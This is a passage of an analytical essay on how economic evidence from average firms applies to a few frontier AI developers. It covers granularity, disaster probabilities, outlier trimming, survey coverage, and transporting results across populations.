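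A local shock can also look like a common one, because trouble in one industry spreads to the industries it supplies. Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2008), in *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, found that common factors account for about 90% of the quarterly variation in industrial production, which seems to leave little room for granularity. The published version, *Sectoral versus aggregate shocks* (2011), adjusts for these supply links and attributes half of the variation since the mid-1980s to shocks in particular sectors, though these are whole industries rather than firms.

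di Giovanni, Levchenko and Méjean (2014), in *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations*, did a similar exercise for individual firms, using the sales of all French firms from 1990 to 2007. The part of growth particular to each firm had 80% of the standard deviation of total sales growth, compared with 53% for shocks common to a sector or the country. (Variances add up and standard deviations don't, so the two figures can exceed 100% together.) Links between firms mattered about three times as much as the direct effect of a firm's size. The researchers infer these links from the way firms' shocks move together, which an unmeasured common cause could also produce, but the shocks did move together more in sectors that buy more from each other.

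These results leave a wide range for how much single firms matter in a large economy, but none of them supports the old assumption that such firms are too small to matter.

### When the average firm stays the same

Granularity concerns year-to-year shocks, but an average firm can also be a poor guide to trends over decades. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines the *labour share*, the part of the value a firm adds that goes to its workers. Between 1982 and 2012, the labour share fell by 18.5 percentage points in American manufacturing as a whole, but the average among surviving firms, weighting each firm equally, fell by only 0.24 points.

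Let $L_i$ be a firm's labour share and $\omega_i$ its share of all value added, and let a bar mark an average that counts each firm once. Then

$$\sum_i \omega_i L_i=\bar L+\sum_i(\omega_i-\bar\omega)(L_i-\bar L).$$

The left side is the labour share of the whole sector. On the right, $\bar L$ is the average firm's labour share, and the last term is negative when large firms pay workers a smaller share of their value added than small firms do. Among surviving firms, this term fell by 18.7 points. Closures and new firms roughly cancelled out. Autor and colleagues attribute the change to the growth of highly productive "superstar" firms that need relatively little labour. The gap between the sector and the average survivor is smaller when benefits are excluded, as payroll's share fell by 16.1 points in the sector and 2.9 at the average survivor.

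A researcher who looked only at the average firm would have correctly concluded that little had changed there, but would have missed nearly all of the decline. We cannot tell from the last term exactly what the large firms did, because it falls both when firms with low labour shares grow and when large firms reduce their own labour shares.

Something similar could happen to AI safety. Suppose two developers have the same amount of compute, and one uses 10% of it for safety while the other uses 2%. Together they use 6% of their compute for safety. If the developer using 2% grows until it has three-quarters of their combined compute, the total share falls to 4%, although neither has changed its policy.

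### Five developers

Epoch AI's median estimates of computing power for the five American developers give an $h$ of 0.47, equivalent to about 4.5 firms of equal size. The uncertainty in the estimates has little effect on $h$, because five firms cannot have an $h$ below 0.45 and the most uneven combination within the published ranges gives about 0.53.

So $h$ is high because there are few developers, not because one is much larger than the others. In this respect the frontier is like a very small country. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) use shocks to large firms to help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies.

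If each of the five developers' safety testing per unit of compute varied independently by 12% a year, their total testing would vary by 5.7%. OpenAI has 28% of their compute, so if it alone halved its testing, the total would fall by 14%. The other four would have to increase theirs by about a fifth to make up for it.

A wider population lowers $h$, but not by enough to make single developers negligible. Adding five Chinese developers with half a million H100 equivalents each (an invented figure) would reduce $h$ to 0.36. If the population were all the AI compute in the world, of which the original five developers use about 38%, $h$ would be at least 0.18, even if every other user were tiny. About 31 firms of equal size would give an $h$ of 0.18.

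Gabaix's formula also requires the developers' decisions to be independent. He found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 between the yearly growth rates of the top hundred American firms. Frontier developers watch each other closely, and their decisions about testing may be much more strongly related. If every pair of developers has a correlation of $\rho$, the volatility of the total becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{h^2+\rho\,(1-h^2)}.$$

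With $\rho=0.5$, the total for the five developers varies 78% as much as a single developer, compared with 47% if they are uncorrelated. This correlation could have different causes. If all five cut their testing in the same year, they may have faced the same impatient investors, or four of them may have followed the fifth. In the second case, one developer's decision changed testing across the whole frontier, but a granular residual would remove much of the evidence of this because it subtracts the average.

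### Output adds up, but disasters may not

The total in Gabaix's theory is a sum, and some harms from AI add up in roughly the same way. If chatbots give bad medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how often each model gives it and how many people use that model. A large developer therefore counts for more, and an improvement at one developer can offset a decline at another.

A catastrophe is different, because a careful developer can't undo one that a careless developer has caused. Let $p_i$ be the chance that developer $i$ causes a disaster in a given year. The chance that it doesn't is $1-p_i$. If the developers' disasters are independent, the chance that all of them avoid one is the product of these terms, so the chance of at least one disaster is

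$$P=1-\prod_i(1-p_i).$$

A developer's size doesn't appear in this formula. If four large developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth with only 2% of the group's compute has a 5% chance, the chance of a disaster is 5.4%. Without the fifth developer, it would be 0.4%.

| | Compute-weighted average risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20% | 5.4% |
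| The four large developers halve their risk | 0.15% | 5.2% |
| The small developer halves its risk | 0.15% | 2.9% |

The compute-weighted average improves by the same amount in both cases, but only the small developer's change makes a disaster much less likely. When the chances are low, $P$ is close to their sum, which is the number of developers times the simple average (here, 5 times 1.08%). The simple average, which counts each developer once, is therefore a better guide to this kind of risk than the compute-weighted one. This does not make a survey of ordinary firms any more useful, because the average has to cover developers that could train a dangerous model, and a bakery that buys AI software has practically no chance of doing so.

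The example also assumes that a developer with 2% of the compute can build something dangerous. If the chance of a disaster rises in proportion to compute, the large developers again account for most of the risk. Chinese developers may be close to the frontier with less compute, but nobody has measured $p_i$, and closeness in capability is not a measurement of it.

Disasters may also differ in scale. If one at a large developer would do ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, the four large developers would account for 44% of the expected harm in the example, compared with 7% if all disasters were equally bad. The assumption of independence matters less, because if the developers' failures tended to coincide, the chance of at least one failure would be lower than the formula gives, but no lower than the riskiest developer's own 5% chance.

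### Size and response

Both models of risk help identify the developers whose behaviour matters most, though the two may lead to different developers. Neither shows how those developers respond to competition, money or rules. Gabaix's main model can't show this either, because in it all firms have the same volatility and differ only in size. A large firm in that model moves the economy even if it behaves exactly like a small one.

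Research on volatility gives a hint that size changes how firms behave. An earlier version of Yeh's paper, *Are firm-level idiosyncratic shocks important for U.S. aggregate volatility?*, suggests that large firms are less volatile because they have market power. Their customers are less sensitive to price, so a large firm reacts less to a given change in its productivity. If frontier developers also reacted less to their rivals, results from ordinary firms would exaggerate the danger of a race. But how a company responds to changes in its own productivity is weak evidence about whether it will cut a safety test when a competitor releases a better model.

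## How do the largest developers drop out of cross-firm studies?

Researchers can't tell whether very large developers respond like other firms without data on them, and these developers are usually missing from the data. Some are never included in the dataset. Researchers drop others as outliers, or keep them but count each as one firm among thousands.

A careful study can have good reasons to leave out all of the largest developers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms’ Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) asked whether companies that invest in AI become riskier for shareholders. They searched about 535 million CVs for AI skills, worked out what share of each company's staff were AI specialists, and compared 2010 with 2018. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with an extra 0.05 rise in the company's *market beta*, which measures how strongly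 its share price moves with the stock market.

A company without a share price has no beta, so the study covers only listed American firms. Babina and colleagues also required at least 20 US employees in both 2010 and 2018, which would have ruled out OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021) even if they had been listed. They excluded the technology sector, including Nvidia and presumably Google and Meta, because they wanted to learn about users of AI rather than write "a case study of a handful of exceptional firms". These exclusions make sense in a study of firms that use AI, but they become a problem when someone cites the 0.05 as a fact about "AI companies".

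### Which developers have public accounts?

Financial databases such as Compustat, which Babina and colleagues used, collect the accounts of listed companies, so until 2026 they did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. SpaceX, which has acquired xAI, went public in June and must now file regular reports such as its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, with trading due to start the next day. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

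OpenAI is further behind. It filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, so outsiders can't read its accounts (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the finance chief told staff the company was aiming to list in 2027, or earlier if growth stayed strong.

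| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | What a database of listed firms can include |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | The whole company |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX, with AI as a separate segment |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | The parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Part of a listed company | The parent company |
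| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential filing | Nothing |

Outsiders learn much more about a company's finances when it lists on a stock exchange. Epoch AI had to rely on press reports for Anthropic's 2025 costs, such as $4.1 billion for training models. It had much better figures for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had published detailed accounts when they listed in January 2026. Anthropic's filing now gives results by quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that third-quarter revenue was about twelve times as high in 2026 as in 2025. In the filing, Anthropic attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, at a higher price, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

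The accounts are much less informative about safety behaviour, since no accounting rule requires a company to report separately what it spends on testing its models for dangers. The filing's list of risks is more informative. In the version of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and on 10 November the company said it had met that definition. Investors can't tell from this warning, or from the company's others, how it will test the next model.

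Researchers will also have to wait for enough data. Anthropic's quarterly tables go back only seven quarters, and an eight-year comparison of share prices like the one by Babina and colleagues could not include the company before the mid-2030s. Even then, researchers would have to choose which firms to compare it with. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its industry code as 7372, for packaged software. Economists often compare firms only with others in the same industry, so they would compare Anthropic with packaged software companies, such as those that sell accounting programs.

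### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have no public accounts of their own, and advertising dominates their parent companies' figures. Even Epoch AI, which tries to estimate the labs' computing power separately, is not sure how much of DeepMind's supports Google's ordinary business.

SpaceX does report AI as a separate segment. In the third quarter the segment had revenue of $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, and capital spending of $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). But Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, the acquisition of the coding company Cursor, the chatbot Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX, so part of the segment's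 revenue is probably rent from another frontier developer.

Sales figures aren't fully comparable between stand-alone developers either. Customers can buy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which keep part of the money. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's part as a cost, whereas until 2026 OpenAI counted only the 20% that it received. Ranking or weighting developers by their sales in those years will therefore make Anthropic look too large relative to OpenAI.

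### Surveys can miss them by chance

Economists use surveys partly because they can reach private companies. Most business surveys are *stratified*, meaning the organisers divide firms into groups by size, industry or region and draw some at random from each group. Size is usually measured by number of employees, so a developer with thousands of staff and a million chips goes into the same top group as supermarket chains and hospitals.

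Suppose five frontier developers are among the large firms that a survey could sample, and the organisers draw one in ten of those firms at random. The chance that they draw none of the five is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If only half the firms they contact reply, the chance that the data include no developer rises to 77%. When the organisers then scale up the answers to represent all large firms, they use answers from firms such as supermarkets to represent the developers.

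Some statistical offices avoid this problem by surveying every firm above a certain size, but confidentiality rules may still prevent researchers from learning or publishing which company gave which answers. Baumann and colleagues' survey of twelve euro-area countries could at best reach an American developer's local office.

### Why researchers remove extreme firms

Even when a frontier developer is in the dataset, its numbers may look so odd that a researcher removes them. Removing odd values is often sensible, because they can be errors. If someone enters a company's revenue in thousands where the database expects millions, the company looks a thousand times too large. Mergers also distort sales figures.

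Correct figures can also mislead. Rijo reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, a profit margin of about −496%. Its operating loss was only $0.7 billion, a margin of −4%. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue its notes because its shares had gained so much value, and that it had $131 billion on hand. In the third quarter, too, the operating loss of $0.6 billion was a small part of the net loss. An economist who uses net profit to measure financial pressure would be right to distrust Anthropic's figure, which would make the company seem close to collapse.

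There is also a purely statistical reason to worry about extreme firms. In a regression with one cause $x$ and one outcome $y$, the slope is

$$\hat\beta=\sum_i \frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar y}{x_i-\bar x}.$$

The second fraction is the slope of a line from the average firm to firm $i$. The regression averages these slopes, weighting each by the squared distance of the firm's $x$ from the mean. A firm ten times as far from the mean as another therefore gets a hundred times the weight.

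In the study by Babina and colleagues, one standard deviation in the growth of AI staff was only 0.26 percentage points. A company that went from no AI specialists to 26% of its workforce would have grown by 100 standard deviations. In a sample with 1,000 other firms, it would have about 91% of the weight, so the "average" slope would mostly describe that company.

Leone, Minutti-Meza and Wasley, in *Influential observations and inference in accounting research*, surveyed the accounting literature and found that the two most common treatments for outliers were trimming and winsorising. Trimming, which accountants also call truncation, means dropping observations beyond chosen cut-offs, while winsorising means capping them at the cut-off, as Gabaix did with growth rates. Gassen and Veenman, in *Taking Outlier Treatment to the Next Level*, bet that anyone who does such research has written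 many times about winsorising "at the top and bottom percentile". In a sample of 5,000 firms, the top percentile is 50 firms. Ranked by compute, those 50 would include every frontier developer, and the same is probably true for growth.

Some researchers object to removing or capping outliers. *Effects of winsorization* quotes the statistician John Tukey, who warned in 1960 that data "de-tailed" by rejecting outliers too vigorously are no longer samples. Leone and colleagues object that researchers choose the cut-offs themselves, often apply them to one variable at a time, and can alter valid data. When they reran three published accounting studies, how they treated outliers affected both the estimates and the conclusions.

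Screening for outliers one variable at a time can also miss the most unusual firms. A company with 200 employees is ordinary, and 100,000 chips is ordinary for a technology giant. A company with both is very unusual, but it would pass a cut-off on each variable. *Identifying and treating outliers in finance* (Adams, Hayunga and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method for detecting unusual combinations of values.

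How worrying it is to remove extreme values depends on whether they are mistakes. Adams, Hayunga and Mansi (2018), in *Diseconomies of Scale in the Actively-Managed Mutual Fund Industry*, re-examined a well-known finding that larger investment funds earn lower returns, and traced it to extreme observations that were largely bad data. If Adams and colleagues are right, removing the outliers was correct, though other economists have defended related findings against the same criticism. Ho, Ryu and Wan, in *Treating Outliers in Corporate Innovation Research*, looked at whether chief executives innovate more when their pay depends on the share price. With conventional regressions, part of the answer depended on a few influential observations and another part on the form of the equation. Innovation is closer to AI development than fund returns are, and extreme values for innovation may well be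 real.

### Trimming on the outcome, the cause or the size

What trimming does to an estimate depends on which variable the researcher trims.

Researchers who drop the largest firms from an otherwise sound study still get a sound estimate for the firms that remain. The target population is smaller, which readers can see if the researchers report the exclusion.

Dropping firms with extreme values of the cause, such as those under the most intense competition, is also fairly harmless if one straight line describes all firms, but it may not. Suppose mild competition makes firms test their products more carefully, because they want a good reputation, while fierce competition makes them rush. The trimmed data would include only the effect of mild competition, so a reader who extends the line to frontier developers would wrongly expect fierce competition to improve safety.

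Trimming on the outcome is worse, because it distorts the estimate even for the firms that remain. Suppose that, without pressure, firms' safety effort changes by −2, 0 or +2 points a year, equally often. Pressure lowers each change by 1 point, to −3, −1 or +1, so the true effect is −1. If a researcher drops every change outside the range −2 to +2, the −3s disappear. The remaining firms under pressure then average 0, the same as firms without pressure, and the estimated effect is 0. If the researcher winsorises instead, each −3 becomes −2, and the estimated effect is −0.67. No firm in this example is large or unusual. The estimates are wrong because trimming removes the worst reactions and winsorising softens them, and those are the reactions someone worried about safety would most want to know about.

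Many economists use logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme values without dropping the firms that have them. On a base-10 scale, a firm with 100 chips scores 2 and a developer with a million scores 6, so the developer counts as three times as large instead of 10,000 times. But the regression then measures proportional changes instead of absolute ones, so a developer that cuts 100,000 hours of testing to 50,000 counts the same as a start-up that cuts ten hours to five. Zero has no logarithm, so firms that spend nothing on safety drop out unless the researcher adds a constant to every figure.

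Ranking firms by computing power compresses the data even more, because it discards the size of the gaps between them. OpenAI ranks first, DeepMind second, and SpaceXAI, with its 620,000 H100 equivalents, fifth. If the sixth firm had 6,000, it would be one place behind SpaceXAI, and two bakeries with almost identical computers could also be one place apart.

### A thousand firms, five of them at the frontier

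Suppose that competitive pressure raises safety effort by 0.2 points at 995 ordinary firms and lowers it by 1.0 at five frontier developers. The average effect is

$$\frac{995\times 0.2-5\times 1.0}{1000}=0.194.$$

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 firms, the effect is −1.0 for each of the five frontier developers and 0.2 for every other firm. Dropping the largest 1% removes ten firms, including all five developers, and leaves an average effect of 0.2. If the five hold 80% of the compute, the average across all 1,000 firms, weighted by compute, is $0.2\times0.2-0.8\times1.0$, or −0.76.

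| Calculation | Effect of pressure on safety effort |
|---|---|
| Each firm counts once | 0.194 |
| Largest 1% trimmed | 0.2 |
| Weighted by compute, five developers hold 80% | −0.76 |
| Weighted by compute, five developers hold 38% | −0.26 |

The last row uses the five American developers' estimated share of the world's AI compute, and the result is still negative.

Trimming moves the estimate here by only 0.006, which no real study could detect. Counting each firm once had already given the developers almost no weight, and they would have to make up one in six of all firms before the simple average fell to zero. So trimming the largest firms is a minor problem unless the study also weighted firms by size or the outliers strongly affected the slope.

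Weighting by compute makes the estimate less precise. If the five developers are equally large, the weighted average of a thousand firms is about as precise as an average of eight equally weighted firms. One odd decision at one developer could change the result, so it's understandable that researchers avoid weighting this way.

They also can't observe the effect at each firm and average it, as the example does. They run a regression, and a regression has its own weights. Suppose the researcher compares firms only within their own group, frontier or ordinary, as economists do when they control for industry. Then each group's weight is proportional to

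$$n_g\,p_g\,(1-p_g),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of firms in the group and $p_g$ is the fraction of them under pressure. If half the ordinary firms are under pressure, their group has a weight of $995\times0.5\times0.5$, or about 249. If all five frontier developers are under pressure, which is quite likely given how closely they compete, their weight is $5\times1\times0$. That is zero. The researcher has trimmed nobody, all thousand firms are in the data, and the estimate is exactly 0.2.

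Weighting this regression by compute doesn't help. The five developers with 80% of the compute are all under pressure, so there is none without pressure to compare them with, and they contribute nothing to the estimate whatever their weight. If one of the five escapes the pressure, the unweighted regression gives 0.196 and the weighted one gives −0.66. The weighted estimate has the right sign but still isn't −0.76, which is the kind of failure that Solon, Haider and Wooldridge warned about. It also depends entirely on that one developer being similar to the other four.

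A regression can thus give a frontier developer almost all the weight, as with the company 100 standard deviations out, or none. The weight depends on how much the developer's exposure to the cause differs from that of similar firms in the data, not on the developer's size.

### What a reader can check

Most of this information is in the data section of a published study, or in the notes under its tables.

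1. Find the list from which the researchers drew their firms, and ask whether a frontier developer could be on it. Besides private companies, they may have excluded foreign firms, certain industries, or firms with only a few years of data.
2. Look up the cut-offs and compare the number of firms before and after. A cut-off of 1% at each end, applied separately to five variables, can remove up to 10% of the sample.
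3. Check which variable the researchers trimmed. If it was the outcome, look for an estimate from the untrimmed data.
4. Find out whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its size. If the researchers compare firms within groups, check that the group containing the largest firms includes some with and some without the cause.
5. Compare the results with and without the largest firms. Babina and colleagues split their sample into thirds by employment and found a positive relationship in each, but the top third of listed companies outside technology is still mostly ordinary business. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, offer a more demanding test, which approximates how few observations one would have to drop to change a study's conclusion. Trying every combination is out of the question, since there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to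 remove ten firms from a thousand. The most influential firms needn't be the largest, so it is worth asking the researchers which ones they were.

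## When can a result be carried from one group of firms to another?

A study's result may apply to frontier developers even if the study included none. Doctors often rely on drug trials when they treat patients who would never have qualified to take part, and they are often right to. Extending a result to a new group is justified when the assumptions behind doing so are true.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, complain that researchers rarely spell these assumptions out. Most writing on the subject lists "threats", meaning reasons why a result might not carry over. Listing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A sceptic who only points out that OpenAI is missing from the data has named a threat,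 but hasn't done the harder work of saying what would have to be true for the result to apply to OpenAI anyway.

### Reweighting by type of firm

Pearl and Bareinboim start with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, one can predict the result in New York by averaging the Los Angeles results for each age group, using New York's mix of ages:

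$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $z$ is an age group and $P^*(z)$ is the share of New Yorkers in it. $P(y\mid do(x),z)$ is the chance of outcome $y$ for people of that age in Los Angeles when the experimenters set the treatment to $x$. The star marks New York. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. For average effects it becomes

$$\tau^*=\sum_z \tau_z\,P^*(z),$$

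where $\tau_z$ is the effect within type $z$.

The same calculation works for firms. Baumann and colleagues estimated that the response to peers' AI investment was 0.84 among firms with below-median sales and 0.43 among the rest. Suppose 90% of a group of European firms would fall in the larger half of that sample. The formula then gives an average response of $0.1\times0.84+0.9\times0.43$, or 0.47, compared with about 0.64 for an even mix.

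Reweighting by type is only right if firms of the same type respond alike in both populations, which depends on how one defines a type. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Language skills don't affect how people respond to the treatment, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers' skills differ because New Yorkers are older, it may make sense to reweight by skill. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result needs no correction. The recorded data can look identical in the two cases, so researchers have to know why the cities differ to decide whether to reweight.

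Weighting firms by number of employees can mislead in the same way. It treats a frontier developer and a supermarket chain with similar staff numbers as the same type of firm, even if a company's response to its rivals depends on its investors or its technology.

The types also have to be fixed before the cause acts. Suppose competition changes how much firms invest, and investment changes how carefully they test their products. A researcher who sorts firms by investment and applies the formula will get the wrong answer, because competition moves firms from one type to another.

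Reweighting may explain little of the difference in results between sites, even when researchers know a lot about the people they study. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments as closely as they could. It used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and politics. The actual results fell outside the predicted ranges more often than they should have. The paper also cites research on welfare-to-work programmes, where differences between participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

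Jin and colleagues did find that, on a suitable scale, the differences reweighting could not remove were often smaller than the ones they could observe. The observed differences can therefore help to put a limit on the hidden ones. But they restrict this conclusion to settings like theirs, where everyone tries to run the same study and the remaining differences are small and accidental. They warn that it may not hold if one study uses students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. It may not hold between a euro-area builder and OpenAI either, because the differences between them are neither small nor accidental.

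### Types of firm that nobody observed

Reweighting gives each firm a weight equal to its type's share of the target population divided by its type's share of the sample. If large firms make up 5% of the sample and 50% of the target population, each large firm gets a weight of ten. If frontier developers make up none of the sample, the calculation divides by zero. The study has no estimate of $\tau_z$ for them, and giving more weight to other firms, such as supermarket chains, can't provide one.

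What is missing is *overlap*, the condition that the studied sample contains firms comparable to those in the target population. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, states it as

$$P(S=1\mid X)>0$$

for every member of the target population. $S=1$ means that the firm or person is in the sample, and $X$ stands for the *moderators*, the characteristics that change the size or sign of the effect.

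Huang's example is a programme that gave cash grants to poor young adults in northern Uganda. Recipients did 337 more hours of vocational training than people who got no grant. Reweighting the sample to match the region's population on characteristics such as age and education lowered the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had filled in an application and passed a screening, and many people in the region would never have applied. If motivation changes what people do with a grant, no weighting can recover the average effect for the region, even with a perfect measure of motivation, because the experiment included nobody without it.

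The resulting error is again $w(\tau_F-\tau_O)$, but $w$ is now the share of the target population that has no counterpart in the sample, and $\tau_F$ and $\tau_O$ are the effects on that group and on everyone else. When none of the target population resembles the sample, $w$ is 1, and Huang concludes that the sample no longer helps to tell how large the effect is. Someone who wants to know only about frontier developers but has a survey of builders and shops may be in this position.

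The surveyed firms need to overlap with frontier developers only on moderators, the characteristics that change the effect being studied. If a survey included no firms with green logos, its results could still apply to such a firm, because logo colour doesn't change the effect. A sceptic therefore has to name a moderator on which frontier developers differ from every firm in the survey.

When part of the target population has no counterpart in the sample, some researchers narrow the target to the members that resemble the sample. This is honest, but the result no longer covers frontier developers.

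### Firms, causes, outcomes and settings

Reweighting deals only with differences between the firms themselves. Egami and Hartman (2023) distinguish four ways a study can differ from the situation someone cares about: in its units (here, the firms), treatment, outcome and setting. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) draws on this classification. The European survey differs from the question of frontier safety in all four ways.

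| Difference in | Survey by Baumann and colleagues | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 3,316 firms, more than half with fewer than 15 employees | A handful of companies that train the most capable models |
| Treatment | News of how many domestic peers have invested in AI | A rival's release of a better model, for example |
| Outcome | Share of planned investment that goes to AI | Testing, security and delayed releases |
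| Setting | Twelve euro-area countries | Mostly the United States and China |

The outcome measured is the biggest obstacle. Even a perfect correction for the other three differences would only predict the share of its investment that a frontier developer plans to put into AI. For a company like Anthropic, that share must already be close to 100%, so it can hardly rise whatever rivals do. A response of 0.57 is therefore arithmetically impossible, and the company could show no response on this measure even if it pays attention to its competitors.

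Researchers have no general way to correct a study's results afterwards if its treatment or outcome differs from the one they care about, so they have to choose close matches before they start.

Researchers can sometimes adjust a result for differences in setting, such as the rules on AI. If some of the surveyed firms faced strict rules and others did not, researchers could estimate the effect in each group and reweight, treating the rules as one more characteristic that varies between firms. If every firm faced the same rules, the data contain no such comparison, and to predict the effect in a country with different rules, researchers would have to assume something about what the rules do.

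### Carrying over the direction but not the size

Carrying over the sign of an effect requires weaker assumptions than carrying over its size. The sign may be enough to tell whether competition makes developers more or less careful, but a regulator needs the size to estimate how many hours of testing a new rule would add.

One approach is to study deliberately varied groups of firms. Suppose competition raises safety effort at small firms, large firms, banks and manufacturers. If the effect at another kind of firm lies between the smallest and largest of these four effects, it must also be positive. A researcher can conclude this without knowing where in the range the effect lies. But the assumption that it lies within the range is least plausible for firms that are extreme in most respects, and frontier developers are extreme in computing power, growth and spending.

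A researcher can test whether an effect is positive in at least $r$ of $K$ groups, even if the result isn't clear in every group. The researcher first calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the true effect were zero. The researcher then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the $r$-th by $K-r+1$. With p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.20, the test for at least three groups gives $2\times0.01=0.02$, which is fairly strong evidence, and the test for all four gives 0.20, which is weak. Neither test covers an unstudied fifth group, unless its effect lies within the range of the others.

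### Extending a trend beyond the data

Without overlap, one can still fit a trend to the firms in the sample and extend it. The weaker response of larger firms in the European survey is an obvious trend to use. Suppose the typical firm had five employees in the smaller half of the sample and 50 in the larger half (both figures are invented). The responses of 0.84 and 0.43 would then give very different predictions for a developer with 5,000 employees, depending on the shape of the trend.

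| Assumed shape of the trend | Predicted response at 5,000 employees |
|---|---|
| Falls by the same amount with each extra employee | −45 |
| Falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size | −0.39 |
| Falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase | 0.11 |
| Stops falling above 50 employees | 0.43 |

All four curves pass exactly through both estimates. The first prediction is absurd, but the other three fit the data equally well and differ even in sign. Surveying another 3,000 firms with five or 50 employees would not show which of them is right.

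Boyarsky and colleagues show how much a prediction can depend on such assumptions in a real case. They took experiments with microcredit (small loans, mostly to poor households) in seven countries and predicted the effect on household revenue in one country from the results in the other six. The countries differed in interest rates, loan sizes and how lenders promoted the loans. The researchers had nine terms to estimate, including squares and combinations of these characteristics, but six countries provide only five independent comparisons, however many borrowers each country has. Without further assumptions, the data placed no limit on the effect in a country whose combination of characteristics fell outside the range they covered.

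The researchers then added three assumptions: the effect of any one characteristic is capped, more expensive loans do not make access to credit more beneficial, and combinations of characteristics matter no more than the characteristics themselves. For Bosnia, this narrowed the prediction to between 37 and 127 units of revenue, and the experimental estimate was 80. For Morocco, the prediction ran from −1,653 to 4,763, and the experimental estimate was 81. Morocco's lending conditions were much further outside the range covered by the other six countries.

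Even the prediction for Bosnia is fragile. Its range includes zero after allowing for sampling error, and dropping any one of the six countries leaves its sign undetermined. A prediction for frontier developers from a survey of small firms would probably resemble the one for Morocco more than the one for Bosnia.

A trend may also change direction beyond the range of most of the data. Ren, Feng and Xiao report something like this in *AI's Double-Edged Sword*, which covers Chinese listed firms between 2006 and 2023. They measured each firm's *distance to default*, which is lower for a firm more likely to fail to pay its debts. They split the firm's AI investment into a benchmark, which follows the market average, and the firm's own deviation from that benchmark. Higher benchmark investment went with a lower risk of default, but a higher deviation went with a greater risk. Overall, when a firm's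 AI assets rose by one standard deviation, its estimated probability of default rose from 1.43% to 1.55%.

If Ren and colleagues are right, someone who extrapolated from firms at the benchmark to a firm that invests far more would get the sign of the effect wrong. But the study doesn't locate a turning point. The deviation is the residual from a regression on the market average, so it is negative for many firms, and the researchers fitted one straight line to all of it. Taken literally, the line implies that a firm below the benchmark also becomes riskier as it catches up. The benchmark moves with the market average from year to year, so its favourable coefficient may partly reflect other things that improved in the same years.

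Few of the firms resembled a frontier developer. AI assets averaged about 1% of sales, even under a broad definition that includes ordinary computers and software, although the highest figure was about 3.5 times sales. The results hold when Ren and colleagues exclude firms whose core business is AI. This makes the findings more credible for ordinary firms, but it also means they depend little on the firms most like OpenAI. A default mainly hurts a company's lenders, so the study is not direct evidence about the safety of the company's models.

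### Partial pooling

The best defence of average-firm evidence is that evidence about any single company is noisy. This defence doesn't require frontier developers to be just like other firms. A new restaurant with two five-star reviews is probably not as good as its rating, so a sensible diner expects something closer to the average restaurant. *Partial pooling* makes this adjustment systematically by moving each firm's estimate towards the mean of all firms.

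Suppose someone has a little direct evidence about one frontier developer. When competitive pressure increased, its safety effort appeared to fall by 1.0 point, but the standard error of that figure, $s$, is 0.6. Across ordinary firms, the mean effect of pressure is a rise of 0.2. The partially pooled estimate is

$$\text{estimate}=w\cdot(\text{own evidence})+(1-w)\cdot(\text{population mean}),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

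In this formula $w$ is the weight on the developer's own evidence, and $\tau$ without a subscript is the standard deviation of the true effects across firms. If firms differ little, $\tau$ is small and an unusual result is probably noise, so the estimate stays near the mean. An unusual result becomes more believable as $\tau$ grows.

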